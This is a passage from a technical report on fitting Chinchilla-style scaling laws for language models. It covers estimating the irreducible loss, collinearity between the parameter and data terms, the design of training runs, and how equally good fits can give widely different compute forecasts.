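The number of characters per token depends on the tokeniser and the text. Scheibner and colleagues report averages between 4.0 and 4.8 for various kinds of English prose. If the Chinchilla tokeniser falls in that range, the original E of 1.6934 is 0.51 to 0.61 bits per character, and the refitted E of 1.8172 is 0.55 to 0.66. The conversion adds more uncertainty than the choice of fit, because the highest average is 20 percent above the lowest, while the two values of E differ by 7 percent.

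Claude Shannon made the classic estimate of the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next character of a text. He thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters of context. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives his estimate as 1 bit per character and finds a similar figure with a language model whose loss was 2.56 nats per token. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024), a paper on cryptography, uses an older, often quoted value of 1.5 bits per letter. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy without a language model, by reducing books from Project Gutenberg to 26 letters and the space and counting how often each substring occurs.

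The newest estimate of E comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which studies how much models disagree when they differ only in their random starting values. The paper uses E to calculate how much of the loss is reducible. Its central estimate for English web pages collected in August 2026 is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A byte of English text is nearly always one character.

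| Source | Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Unicity Distance* | English, letters only | older quoted value | 1.5 |
| Shannon | printed English | human guesses | about 1 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | English at 3 to 4 characters per token | measured model loss | 0.92 to 1.23 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | books, 27 symbols | substring statistics | 0.77 |
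| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla's text | extrapolated E | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla's text | extrapolated E | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | web pages, August 2026 | measured loss of a 9.7-billion-parameter model | 0.64 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | web pages, August 2026 | extrapolated floor | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

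Chinchilla's E is of the right order of magnitude for the entropy of English, but the agreement is too loose to confirm that E measures this entropy. The estimates being compared use different texts and alphabets, and removing capitals and punctuation changes what there is to predict. Some are also measured losses, while others are extrapolated floors. Because KL divergence is never negative, a model's loss on a large sample of unseen text is an upper bound on the entropy. Better predictors and longer contexts can only lower that bound, which probably explains much of the fall in estimates since Shannon. An extrapolated floor may be above or below the true entropy. A measured loss below the floor would show that it is too high, but no measured loss could show that it is too low.

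### Why E is hard to estimate

Along the compute-optimal frontier, the law has the form L = E + K·C^(−γ), where K is a constant. The rate at which the loss falls as ln C rises is then

γ(L − E)

A researcher can use runs around a single compute budget to estimate the loss and the rate at which it falls as compute grows, but not γ and E separately. A higher E makes L − E smaller, but a larger γ can offset this and give the same rate. To separate them, the researcher has to measure how quickly the rate itself declines as compute grows.

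The two Chinchilla fits show how well a higher E and steeper exponents can compensate for each other. At 10^20 FLOP, both predict a frontier loss of 2.553 nats. The original fit's larger reducible loss (0.860 nats against 0.736) offsets its smaller γ (0.155 against 0.178), so doubling the compute lowers the loss by nearly the same amount, 0.088 nats in the original fit and 0.086 in the refit. With each tenfold increase in compute, this gain shrinks by 30 percent in the original fit and 34 percent in the refit. Detecting that difference requires precise loss measurements over a wide range of compute budgets.

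E is harder to estimate because none of the Chinchilla runs came close to it. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses from a colour scale that starts at 2.00 nats, so even the best runs were at least about 0.18 nats above the refitted E. Getting within 0.01 nats of the refitted E would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, and getting that close to the original E would take about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much estimates of E vary by chance. They drew several independent samples of 128 training runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, and fitted the law to each sample. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from them, and the estimates of E varied widely. The architecture, text and tuning procedure were the same for every sample, so only sampling error can explain the spread.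 These models are tiny, and larger runs should determine E better. But Lourie and colleagues argue that estimates of E are unreliable until the curve begins to level off, and the Chinchilla runs also stop well before that point.

Uncertainty about E can reverse a practical conclusion. In the same paper, Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the normalisation layers that keep the numbers inside the network to a standard scale. They fitted a scaling law to each design at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked the predictions at 134 million. With a separate E for each design, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some scale beyond the experiment, but with a shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the check could not show which was right. Lourie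 and colleagues preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the scales they tested, where the laws are most reliable.

The choice of formula can move E even further. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two laws to the same losses. The Chinchilla law gave E = 0.2193, while Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the data exponent varies with model size, gave a limit of 0.0000008. The two laws had similar average errors, 1.03 percent for Chinchilla and 0.82 percent for Farseer. On three larger runs, the Chinchilla law's predictions were all too high, by 1.7 to 3.5 percent. An overestimated E would produce this error, but wrong exponents could too.

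Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit near zero. In a finite corpus, a prefix of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice, so it has only one observed continuation and the empirical entropy is zero. This is a good argument for text the model has memorised, but it is much weaker for unseen text, which the scaling law describes, because a unique prefix can still have many plausible continuations.

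### The two Chinchilla fits along their frontiers

Putting the best N and D into each law gives two equations for the lowest loss at a compute budget C:

original: L = 1.6934 + 0.602·(C/10^21)^(−0.155)

refit: L = 1.8172 + 0.488·(C/10^21)^(−0.178)

| Compute (FLOP) | Original fit | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.553 | 2.553 | 0.000 |
| 10^21 | 2.295 | 2.306 | 0.010 |
| 10^24 | 1.900 | 1.960 | 0.060 |
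| 10^28 | 1.743 | 1.845 | 0.102 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

At 10^21 FLOP the predictions differ by 0.010 nats, about the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read a single loss off the plot. The gap then widens towards the difference between the two values of E. At about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the loss predicted by the original law falls to 1.817, the refit's value of E. For larger budgets, the original law predicts losses that no amount of compute could reach under the refit. Meta has already exceeded that budget, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B.

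The disagreement looks even larger when measured in compute. The refit predicts a loss of 1.845 at 10^28 FLOP, while the original law predicts the same loss at 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,300 times less compute. A forecaster using the two laws to estimate when a model would reach that loss would get dates many years apart.

The refit is clearly better than the original fit, because the original optimiser stopped early, but it also leaves E uncertain. Its standard error for E is 0.03, so a 95 percent interval is about 0.12 nats wide, as large as the whole improvement the refit predicts between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP. Errors in the other constants offset an error in E near the data, but they can't do so far beyond it, because A/N^α and B/D^β are almost zero there.

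### What goes wrong when E is zero, fixed or borrowed

Some researchers leave out E, which turns the law into a straight line on logarithmic axes. When Barkeshli and colleagues tried this with six models from Pythia, a public family trained on 300 billion tokens, the fitted exponent fell by nearly half and the mean squared error became almost ten times larger. The exponent falls because the slope on logarithmic axes is γ(L − E)/L, which is less than γ. On the original Chinchilla frontier at 10^21 FLOP, this slope is 0.041, about a quarter of γ.

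A pure power law has a smaller exponent, but its forecast is far too optimistic because, without E, the predicted loss has no floor and keeps falling. With the right loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP, it predicts a loss of 1.73 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 1.19 at 10^28, whereas the original Chinchilla law predicts 1.90 and 1.74.

Another option is to take E from a published estimate of entropy. At 4.0 to 4.8 characters per token, Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character is 2.8 to 3.3 nats per token. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.92 is far below that range, so the reducible loss would be negative. A more plausible value of E can still mislead, because the fitted exponent depends on it.

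The losses in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* show how much a forecast depends on E, which the paper puts between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. The smallest model in the open Delphi family has 447 million parameters and a loss of 0.665, and the largest has 9.7 billion and a loss of 0.446. If E is 0.260, a power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.25 and predicts a loss of 0.318 for a model with a trillion parameters, provided its training data grow in step. If E is 0.334, the exponent is 0.35 and the prediction is 0.356. The first prediction, 0.318, is therefore below the lowest loss possible under the second value of E. The paper names uncertainty in E as its most important limitation.

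Fixing E also makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Zhao and Ren's error band for an extrapolated loss assumes that E is known. Estimating E adds uncertainty that is correlated with the uncertainty in the coefficient and the exponent. Ideally, a forecaster who takes E from elsewhere would refit the other constants for several values of E and report the range of forecasts.

Borrowing E from a different dataset is even riskier. Luo and colleagues measured losses of about 0.25 nats per token on code, far below Chinchilla's E of 1.69, so that E cannot be the minimum loss for code. Even with identical text, changing the tokeniser changes E. A tokeniser that packs 4.8 characters into each token instead of 4.0 divides the same total loss among fewer tokens, which would raise an E of 1.69 to 2.03. Reporting losses per byte corrects for the tokeniser, but not for differences in text or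 context length. Zhao and Ren add that a new training method can change both the floor and the slope, so an E from 2022 may not hold for today's models.

### Flattening losses and human-level ability

A plot of loss against the logarithm of compute flattens as it approaches E, even while models are still removing most of their avoidable error. Most of the loss is E, which no model can remove, so a large cut in the reducible loss (the part above E) changes the total only a little. In the original Chinchilla law, going from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the total loss by 8 percent and the reducible loss by 76 percent. In the refit, the figures are 6 and 81 percent.

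The average loss also doesn't show which tokens improve. If one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1000, or 0.0022 nats. That is about a tenth of a percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss, yet the model would now usually get the argument right. Small errors per token also add up over a long text, so a tiny reduction in average loss can matter a great deal for a task that takes thousands of tokens.

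Capabilities may still stop rising, because the last improvements in loss might come from predicting rare names or page formatting. Lourie and colleagues find that small models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their loss is the same, but the relationship between loss and capability varies widely between tasks and is not always monotonic. A forecaster cannot tell from the shape of the loss curve alone whether a capability is about to level off or improve sharply.

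A loss equal to E would not make a model as able as a human. If E is only the lowest loss a model family can reach, a model that reaches it may still be weak. A two-layer transformer at its limit of 2.80 nats per token, for example, would still write poorly because it could use only the previous 100 tokens. If E is the entropy of the text, a model that reached it could continue any passage with the same probabilities as the source. It would reproduce expert reasoning where the text called for it, but also the mistakes of everyone else who wrote the training data. It would also have been trained only on text, which leaves out much of what people can do.

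A model can match people without reaching E, because people are not ideal predictors of text. Shannon's estimate from human guesses was about 1 bit per character, while the largest Delphi model reaches 0.64 on web text. The comparison is rough because the texts and the amounts of context differ, but models have probably been better than people at predicting text for years. Since no finite budget can reach E, a forecast of human-level ability has to pick some loss above it, and the entropy of the text does not determine how far above.

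## Why training runs often cannot tell the parameters apart

E is hard to estimate because no training run reaches a loss close to it. A and B are hard to estimate because many researchers train every model in a series at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often Chinchilla's 20. The parameter term and the data term then shrink together as the models grow, which statisticians call collinearity. The losses determine little more than the sum of the two terms, and more precise measurements may not fix this.

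### Two laws with the same losses

Suppose that every run has D = kN for some fixed ratio k, and that α = β. The scaling law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = E + ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α

The runs can determine E, α and ψ. But every pair of A and B that gives the right ψ fits them equally well.

For example, let E = 1.8, α = β = 1/3 and k = 27. Then k^α = 3 and ψ = A + B/3. The pair A = 400, B = 1,200 and the pair A = 600, B = 600 both give ψ = 800.

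| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss if A = 400, B = 1,200 | Loss if A = 600, B = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.4 billion | 27 | 3.400 | 3.400 |
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 27 | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 27 | 2.200 | 2.200 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 | 2.600 | 2.400 |
| 8 billion | 13.8 trillion | 1,728 | 2.050 | 2.125 |

At 27 tokens per parameter, the two laws predict the same loss for models of every size, so a forecaster who will stay at that ratio doesn't need to know A and B. At 1,728 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio of Llama 3 8B, their predictions differ by 0.075 nats. The laws also imply different ways to divide compute between parameters and tokens. With equal exponents, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), which is 27 under the first law and 1 under the second. A researcher who trained every model at 27 could not tell from the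 losses whether 27 was a good choice.

In practice α and β usually differ a little, so the two terms fall at slightly different rates, but the difference is very hard to detect. With the gap of 0.06 between Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents, the ratio of the two terms changes by only 18 percent over a 15-fold range of model sizes. The resulting curve differs from a single power law by at most 0.08 percent of the reducible loss. If the reducible loss is 1 nat, that is 0.0008 nats, about a third of the random variation that Hoffmann and colleagues measured between identical models. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the gap is only 0.018, which makes the deviation about 11 times smaller.

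### The Jacobian and the condition number

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how severe this confusion is. It uses the Jacobian, a table with one row for each run and one column for each constant. Each entry is the rate at which the run's predicted loss changes as that constant changes. This rate is 1/N^α in the column for A and 1/D^β in the column for B.

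For the first three runs in the example, the A column is 1/500, 1/1,000 and 1/2,000, and the B column is 1/1,500, 1/3,000 and 1/6,000. Each run's B entry is a third of its A entry, so raising A by 1 and lowering B by 3 leaves all three predictions unchanged.

If the columns are nearly proportional, that kind of trade changes the fitting error only slightly. The condition number measures how slight the change is, as the ratio of the error's largest curvature to its smallest. Kricheli and colleagues calculate it for A and B alone. The standard error in any direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature in that direction, so a condition number of 10,000 means that the worst-determined combination of A and B has a standard error 100 times that of the best-determined one.

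To see how the condition number depends on the exponents, divide each run's entry in the B column by its entry in the A column:

u = N^α/D^β = k^(−β)·N^(α−β)

If u is the same for every run, the columns are exactly proportional. Otherwise the flattest curvature is roughly proportional to the variance of u. For a small gap, N^(α−β) is approximately 1 + (α−β) ln N, so this variance is proportional to (α−β)². The steepest curvature barely changes. Hence, for runs at a single ratio,

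condition number of (A, B) ∝ 1/(α − β)²

Halving the gap quadruples the condition number. A narrow range of model sizes also raises it, because ln N then varies less. With the original Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues trained, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000. When all five constants are free, the exponents add a second nearly flat direction. The condition number of the whole fit then grows roughly as the inverse sixth power of the gap. Kricheli and colleagues calculated this rate numerically but did not prove it.

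They also prove that the confidence interval for A widens relative to the interval for ψ at least as fast as 1/|α − β|. This bound is weak in practice. At a gap of 0.06 between α and β, it guarantees only that the interval for A is at least 0.16 times as wide as the interval for ψ. They calculated directly, for one ratio, that it is around 10,000 times as wide.

Changing the error measure would not help much, because the near-proportional columns come from the choice of runs. This holds for squared error and most smooth alternatives.

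### A test before training

Using several ratios separates the two columns, provided the ratios are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that a researcher can apply before training anything. It needs only the planned ratios k₁, k₂ and so on, a rough value of β and the highest acceptable condition number, κ:

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / κ

The variance and the mean are taken over the planned ratios, with the same model sizes at each. With β = 0.28 and κ = 100, a plan with ratios of 20 and 400 passes, because the left side is 0.0151 and the right side is 0.0123. A plan with ratios of 20 and 100 fails, because the left side is 0.0061 and the right side is 0.0128. A plan with a single ratio always fails, because its variance is zero. Adding more ratios between the extremes lowers the variance, so the spread matters more than the number of ratios.

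Kricheli and colleagues searched 206 candidate papers and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D and whose tokens-per-parameter ratios they could recover. At κ = 100, 11 of these had enough variance in the ratio and 13 did not, including three that used only one ratio. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, have 5.55 times the required variance. The OLMo ladder, a series of small models trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, has 0.47 times the required variance. DataDecide, a study of training data, used 100 tokens per parameter throughout. Its eight scaling-law variants failed to beat a simple comparison of models at a single scale, as one might expect from collinearity, although there may be other reasons.

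These verdicts are rough. Most of the failures miss the target by less than a factor of four, which means the runs determine the split between A and B only weakly, but the fit is still usable. The formula is also an approximation for a small gap, and it can be wrong several-fold in either direction. On ten of the model sizes in the experiment, the exact condition number for ratios of 20 and 100 is 80, which meets the target, while the formula's estimate misses it. Kricheli and colleagues recommend calculating the exact number from the planned N and D. Even the exact number depends on units, since counting tokens in billions would change it without changing what the runs can determine.

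A set of runs can pass and still leave A and B poorly determined. The Chinchilla runs pass easily, yet in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues the standard error of B is 62 percent of its value. The main cause is probably uncertainty in β. B is the size of the data term for a model trained on a single token, far fewer than any real run uses. At 10 billion tokens, if β rises by its standard error of 0.02, B has to rise by 58 percent to keep the data term the same. The uncertainty in B has little effect on forecasts near the data, because they depend on B/D^β as a whole.

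Varying the ratio of D to N between runs can still leave A and B impossible to separate. If D is proportional to N^(α/β) across the runs, then A/N^α and B/D^β are exactly proportional to each other, even though every run may have a different ratio of D to N. The compute-optimal frontier is a curve of this kind, because αA/N^α = βB/D^β at every point on it. A researcher who trains only compute-optimal models therefore cannot separate A from B, however much α and β differ. Separating them requires models that are too large or too small for their compute budgets.

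### How much varied ratios helped in experiments

To test this, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections: C4, RedPajama, Wikipedia, Cosmopedia and peS2o. They compared two sets of runs of about equal size. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter at each of ten model sizes. The other paired each of the ten smallest model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so its ratios ran from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each set, including the Chinchilla law and the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues, and used the fits to predict the losses of the same held-out runs.

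The varied plan gave better predictions in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. Its typical error was 0.156 nats, compared with 0.237 for the narrow plan, even though the narrow plan fitted its own training runs more closely. The comparisons repeat 50 combinations of text, law and training stage with 30 random seeds for the optimiser, so they are not independent. The varied plan still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations.

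Much of the advantage came from held-out runs outside the narrow plan's range of ratios, where the varied plan won 98.7 percent of comparisons. It won 72.1 percent on held-out runs just beyond the narrow plan's own range, and the two plans were about even on Wikipedia and RedPajama. Collinearity would produce this pattern, since the predictions of the two laws in the example above differ only away from the line. But the same pattern would be expected if the formula were slightly wrong and the narrow plan had to extrapolate further.

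The advantage shrank when Kricheli and colleagues compared subsets of the narrow plan that failed the test with equally large varied sets covering a similar area. For the Chinchilla law, the varied sets won 68.5 percent of the time on average, but only about half the time on Cosmopedia and peS2o. On ten public collections of training losses, they won half the comparisons at κ = 100. At a billion parameters and above, none of the subsets from the five collections with fully trained runs passed the test, so those data could not show whether passing helps at that scale.

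The theory is therefore most convincing for a single ratio, while the experiments mainly show that covering a wide range helps. Kricheli and colleagues acknowledge that their variance argument does not by itself explain the wins over plans with several ratios. The largest gap in the experiment, for the Kaplan formula on RedPajama, came from bias rather than ill-conditioning.

The experiment also covered only one architecture, English text and one training recipe. Its models were small, and small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 configurations at each scale, and found an accurate one only when they tried 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Imperfect tuning may therefore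 cause some of the errors in any experiment on models this small.

In one pair of fits to the Wikipedia runs, the Chinchilla law implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36 with the narrow plan and as C^0.68 with the varied plan. The varied fit also put E at zero, the lowest value allowed, so its exponent is not trustworthy either. Varying the ratios removes one source of confusion, but E and the exponents can still trade off against each other.

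### Three, four or five free constants

If the data cannot determine all five constants, a researcher can estimate fewer and make assumptions about the rest. Each assumption makes the fit more stable because it leaves less to estimate from the data.

| Free constants | Restriction | Gain | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ, α, E | all runs at one ratio | stable with few runs | future models keep the same ratio, and α is close to β |
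| A, B, α, β | E fixed | narrower intervals for the exponents | the chosen E is right for this text and tokeniser |
| A, B, α, E | β = α | no need to measure the gap | the best ratio is the same at every budget |
| A, B, α, β, E | none | predictions for any N and D | the runs cover enough ratios and scales |

The three-constant law is the safest choice for forecasting a larger model at the same ratio. Fitting it takes at least three model sizes, and it loses little accuracy if α and β are slightly different. If they differ by 0.06 and E is right, a single power law that matches the curve at the largest run underestimates the reducible loss of a model 100 times larger by about 1 percent. The law cannot predict how the loss would change at another ratio, so it cannot be used to choose a split between model size and data.

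Fixing E mainly helps with the trade-off between E and the exponents. It doesn't reduce the collinearity between A and B, because their columns stay the same. Tying the exponents (α = β) makes A and B exactly inseparable if every run has the same D/N ratio, so it is useful only when the runs cover two or more ratios. The Chinchilla refit gives some support for tying them, since its estimate of β/(α+β) is within one standard error of 0.5, the value that equal exponents imply.

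Lourie and colleagues tested tying the exponents (α = β), which reduces the law's constants from five to four. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of larger ones. Tying slightly improved the predictions at 268 million parameters but worsened those at 67 to 134 million. Lowering the learning rate properly towards the end of each run cut the squared prediction error at 268 million by 98 percent. On this evidence, training the models better matters far more than tying the exponents.

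Another way to fit fewer constants is to borrow some from a different family of models. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from earlier work and estimated only E, B and β. For the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent, using only checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models. But for OPT, an older family from Meta, the error at 175 billion parameters was 15 percent when they extrapolated from 30 billion and 37 percent when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion. Borrowing constants can save a lot of training, but it may work well for one family and poorly for another.

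Choshen and colleagues also noticed that the ratio of each term's coefficient to its exponent is similar across model families, and suggest that the law may have fewer than five degrees of freedom. Estimation noise could also explain the similarity. Errors in a coefficient and its exponent compensate for each other, so noisy estimates of a single law would show much the same pattern.

### Choosing which models to train

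The most direct remedy is to train at two ratios that are far apart. Kricheli and colleagues recommend splitting the runs evenly between them and using the same widely spaced model sizes at both. With β = 0.28 and κ = 100, their test requires the higher ratio to be at least 4.5 times the lower one if the lower one is 1, 13.4 times if it is 20, and 37 times if it is 50. Adding a third ratio in the middle makes A and B slightly harder to tell apart but lets the researcher check whether the formula fits there.

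A run at ratio k takes about 6kN² FLOP, so training at ratios of 1 and 20 takes a twentieth as much compute as training the same model sizes at ratios of 20 and 400. Under the law, the two plans determine A equally well, because dividing every ratio by 20 only rescales the B column. But the law may not hold for models trained on very little text, as the five outliers in the Chinchilla data suggest.

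Losses recorded during training also provide varied ratios of tokens to parameters without extra compute, since N stays fixed while D grows. A run that ends at 20 tokens per parameter passes through 2 on the way, so its losses cover a tenfold range. Choshen and colleagues recommend discarding the losses from roughly the first 10 percent of training, based on evidence from 485 published models. The losses within one run share much of their random error, so they provide less information than losses from the same number of separate runs. They can also be distorted by the learning-rate problem that misled Kaplan and colleagues.

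A researcher who cares only about a particular forecast can choose the runs that would improve it most. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing them one at a time. The method starts with a few of the cheapest runs and fits the law from 64 starting points, which gives several plausible sets of constants. The forecast's uncertainty then combines the uncertainty around each set with the disagreement between sets. For every run the researcher could do next, the method estimates how much the result would reduce this uncertainty and divides that by a power of the run's cost to get a score. It picks the run with the highest score and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

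Li and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of existing runs and 65 formulas. On most collections, it came close to or exceeded the accuracy of a fit to all the data while using 10 percent of the total training compute, but two collections needed up to half. The collection closest to this report's subject has 404 runs that vary N and D, and its formula has nine constants. The table gives R² on seven high-compute held-out runs, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average of those runs.

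| How the next run is chosen | 1% of cost | 5% of cost | 10% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| To reduce uncertainty in the constants | −0.11 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| To reduce uncertainty in the forecast, using one best fit | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| To reduce uncertainty in the forecast, using several fits | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A fit to all 404 runs scored 0.91. On this collection, choosing runs to improve the forecast helped a lot when the budget was small, while keeping several fits added almost nothing. A forecaster can therefore do well without determining every constant, as long as the chosen runs constrain the combination of constants that the forecast depends on.

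Fitting to the selected runs sometimes works better than fitting to all the data, because the formulas are imperfect and a fit to everything can match the many low-compute runs well but the large ones poorly. Discarding the low-compute runs did not work as well. Averaged over the eight collections, the half of the runs that used the most compute scored 0.61, and the selected runs scored 0.79. Li and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable if the formula is badly wrong, especially if behaviour changes abruptly at scales beyond the small runs.

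Stopping unpromising runs early saves even more compute but yields less information. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains all the candidate models briefly, continues only the most promising and repeats. Small models improve fastest at first, so the method uses a statistical model of the learning curves to predict which candidates will eventually do best. It used up to 98.7 percent less compute than training every candidate fully. However, Schram and colleagues fit only a power law between loss and compute, with no E and no separate terms for N and D. Their method favours models near the compute-optimal frontier, where A and B are hardest to separate. To estimate all five constants, a researcher would have to continue some of the runs that the method stops.

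Choshen and colleagues found that larger models generally give better predictions, though one large model is not always better than several small ones. A single outlier can spoil a fit. Researchers can also start training the target model and extrapolate its loss curve, but a reliable prediction takes up to 30 percent of the full run. Choshen and colleagues' best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. That is accurate enough to compare many design choices, and far better than the 18 percent average error from assuming that the large model will do no better than the best small one. But 4 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.077 nats, about two thirds of the improvement that the original law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

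## Equally good fits that give different long-range forecasts

Well-chosen training runs make the constants easier to estimate, but many different sets of constants may still fit those runs almost equally well. Picking the set with the lowest fitting error is then a form of overfitting. With five constants and often only a few dozen runs, E and the exponents shift to absorb random noise or a badly tuned small model, which slightly improves the fit to the training runs but makes the forecast worse. This overfitting is less visible than usual because the law's two variable terms only fall as N and D increase, so the curve can't wiggle to pass through every noisy point.

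The three laws below show how little of this is visible in the data. Each gives the lowest loss achievable with a compute budget C as L = E + K·C^(−γ). The middle row is the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The other two use E = 1.75 and E = 1.88, with K and γ adjusted so that each curve matches the refit's losses at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP.

| E | γ | Loss at 10^19 | Loss at 10^20 | Loss at 10^21 | Loss at 3 × 10^23 | FLOP needed for a loss of 2.02 |
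|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.163 | 2.927 | 2.559 | 2.306 | 1.969 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| 1.82 | 0.178 | 2.927 | 2.553 | 2.306 | 1.994 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 1.88 | 0.196 | 2.927 | 2.548 | 2.306 | 2.020 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

Suppose a laboratory's training runs all use between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. In that range, the losses predicted by the first and last laws differ by at most about 0.011 nats, or 0.4 percent. At 300 times the largest budget, the predictions differ by 0.05 nats, and the two laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.02 nats differ by a factor of 3.5.

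Plotted over the possible constants, the fitting error forms a long, narrow, curved valley, and these laws lie along its floor. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) explains such valleys, which are common, with an argument about interpolation. Once a smooth curve passes through a few data points, it has little freedom to move at the points in between, so those points add little information. A few combinations of constants therefore largely determine the fit, and the rest hardly affect it. One of the paper's examples is a sum of decaying exponentials, and the scaling law has this form because A/N^α = A·exp(−α ln N). On a sum of four exponentials, with deliberately awkward starting points, BFGS (a close relative of the usual L-BFGS) found the best fit in only 8 percent of attempts.

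The same argument explains why a fit with unreliable constants can still predict well near its data. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models with up to 983 million parameters. They estimated E at 1.418 with a standard error of 0.25, and B at 529 with a standard error of 1,300. The typical error on a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters was still only 0.017 nats, because that model was less than twice as large as the largest in the fit. At 300 times the compute, the data no longer constrain the curve.

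### How far apart the forecasts can be

Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. Their first demonstration uses ten artificial losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2 percent noise. They designed the underlying curve, a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, so that several laws would fit well. They fitted a law with three constants, E, A and α, starting one search near each half of the curve. The two fits have errors within 0.12 percent of each other, and the better one is within 0.02 percent of the lowest possible error. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest budget in the data, the fits differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

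This proves that the problem can be severe. To check whether it usually is, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked at four real sets of runs.

| Runs | Number | Compute range (FLOP) | 300 times the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's models on the DCLM web corpus | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, read off the published plots | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
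| Llama 3, read off the published plots | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |

They fitted the five-constant law to each dataset by the direct surface fit, from 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other sets of constants whose fitting error was no higher than the fitted law's, and kept the two that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest budget, at 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A forecaster using the standard procedure would have had no reason to prefer the fitted law to either extreme based on fitting error alone.

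Part of that spread, however, comes from searches that missed the best fit. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the true minimum, and the larger the error, the easier it is for very different laws to match it. A better search would rule out many of those laws. Using more starting points generally narrowed the bands, though on Llama 3 a search from 32 points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

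A rough statistical threshold helps to judge these percentages. If the errors of n runs are independent and normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for a forecast includes the predictions of every fit whose squared error is within a fraction exp(3.84/n) − 1 of the minimum. For 81 to 149 runs, that fraction is about 3 to 5 percent, though the Huber function would change the figures somewhat. By this standard, a fit 2 percent above the minimum is as believable as the best one, while a fit 180 percent above it is the result of a failed search. The 146-fold figure may therefore overstate the range of forecasts consistent with the data. For the ten artificial points, the threshold is almost 50 percent, so a 1 percent tolerance is very strict and the 74.6-fold gap understates the statistical uncertainty.

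A wide band also doesn't mean that the chosen fit will miss. Delphi's developers made a successful forecast over this same 300-fold distance.

### Branch-and-bound fitting

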